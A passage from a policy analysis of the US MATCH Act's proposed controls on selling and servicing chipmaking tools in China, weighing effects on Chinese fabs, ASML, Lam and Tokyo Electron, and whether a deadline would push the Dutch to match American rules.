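Analysts at the broker Bernstein called the bill much stricter than any earlier restriction and thought it could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. They also expected it to make existing equipment nearly impossible to maintain, but that forecast assumed a ban on servicing and now depends on how many licences Washington would grant.

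Even if their technology stopped advancing, Chinese fabs could still increase their output of advanced chips by assigning more of their existing immersion machines to them and by improving yields. The ban on new machines would matter more as the old ones wore out.

VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* reports that China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by early 2026 and can make about five a year itself. If Chinese fabs have been buying roughly 40 immersion machines a year since 2024, domestic production could replace only about an eighth of those purchases. Domestic production would probably grow if a ban gave the fabs no alternative, but it would have to grow very quickly to fill the gap.

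VietTimes expects the memory makers CXMT and YMTC to suffer most and Samsung and SK Hynix to benefit. CXMT began mass-producing a new generation of DRAM in September 2026 by multipatterning on DUV machines, which wears the machines out faster and makes regular maintenance more important. But both Chinese companies have reportedly stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban alone might affect them less at first.

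#### Ordinary chips

A country-wide ban on immersion machines would also restrict China's production of 28-nanometre chips. Castellano estimates that a large fab needs ten machines, so losing 40 a year would prevent China from equipping up to four such fabs. The real number would be lower, because memory makers and advanced fabs also use these machines.

Existing fabs could keep producing, so the ban would not cause an immediate shortage. Carmakers and appliance makers would face shortages later if demand grew and companies outside China had not built enough new capacity. Some of the bill's supporters would welcome slower Chinese growth in ordinary chips, but the White House reportedly asked for older production to be spared, which suggests it was worried about the consequences.

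Restricting servicing could have a much quicker effect. If Washington refused most servicing licences, 28-nanometre fabs might start to lose output within a year or two. The committee's version would let officials approve repairs at those fabs while refusing them at SMIC's advanced ones, so the concession on servicing could protect buyers of ordinary chips as well as ASML's revenue.

#### Toolmakers' research budgets

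ASML could lose its Chinese sales without having to cut research spending below recent levels. Its forecast for 2026 implies sales of about €35 billion outside China, more than its total sales in 2025. ASML would still have less to spend than it would without the bill, and a fall in demand for AI chips would make the loss harder to absorb.

Other companies depend on China more, but the bill would affect a smaller part of their business there. Lam got 35% of its revenue from China in the September quarter of 2026, and the Senate's broader list of tools could put a large share of that at risk. Tokyo Electron got 27% of its sales from China in early 2026. If restricted companies still accounted for 21% of those sales, as in its fiscal 2024, losing them would cut its total sales by roughly 6%. It would lose more if the ban on immersion machines kept other Chinese customers from building fabs.

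### Whether a deadline would help

The best argument for a deadline is that allies have seen American officials ask for tighter controls for years and then not act when they didn't get them. A legal duty to act makes the threat of American action more believable. It also lets American negotiators blame Congress, as the administration has already done with the EU. The Dutch responded to pressure over EUV machines in 2019 and immersion machines in 2023, although they described the decisions as their own.

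The newsletter amuse on X argues that a deadline would prevent useful compromises. Jetten might offer to stop servicing equipment at several of China's most advanced fabs immediately, share information about customers and let American officials verify compliance. In return, he might want case-by-case licensing for some older fabs. Trump could reasonably prefer this to a wider restriction that took longer to work, but under the MATCH Act he could accept it as a final settlement only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls.

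This is mainly an objection to the requirement for equivalent controls. Congress could keep the deadline and let officials accept a partial agreement if it did more for American security than acting alone. The Senate bill comes closer to allowing this because officials decide whether diplomatic options are exhausted. The committee's version gives officials less discretion and specifically forbids them to use the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

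In 2023 the Dutch took 177 days from announcing their controls to putting them into force, which would have missed the Senate's normal deadline but met the committee's. They could refuse licences for immersion machines much sooner, without any new law, and the bill accepts licensing policies that have the same practical effect. Controls on everything sold to particular fabs would take longer, because the Dutch have no equivalent of the Entity List and might need a new legal basis.

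More time would also let Chinese fabs buy more machines. At a rate of about 40 immersion machines a year, they could receive 16 in 150 days or 26 in 240. If ASML shipped them machines at its 2024 rate of about 90 a year, they could receive 37 or 59. The Dutch could prevent this by refusing licences during the talks, but they would be giving up part of what they were negotiating over.

A more basic weakness is that the penalty for refusing is nearly the same as what Washington is asking for. ASML would lose most of its machine sales to China whether the Netherlands matched the American rules or refused. If the Dutch matched them, they would keep control of the licences, but Beijing would blame them more. They could reasonably choose to refuse, hope that Trump delayed the rules, and leave Washington responsible if he did not.

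Incentives could change that calculation. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best path and directs officials to assess what incentives they could offer, but it does not fund or promise any. Washington could offer tariff relief, a formal role in deciding which tools to control, or support if China retaliated. A deadline would probably help if Washington made such an offer, especially on immersion machines, for which the Dutch already require export licenses. Without an offer, the deadline is more likely to lead to American controls than to an agreement.
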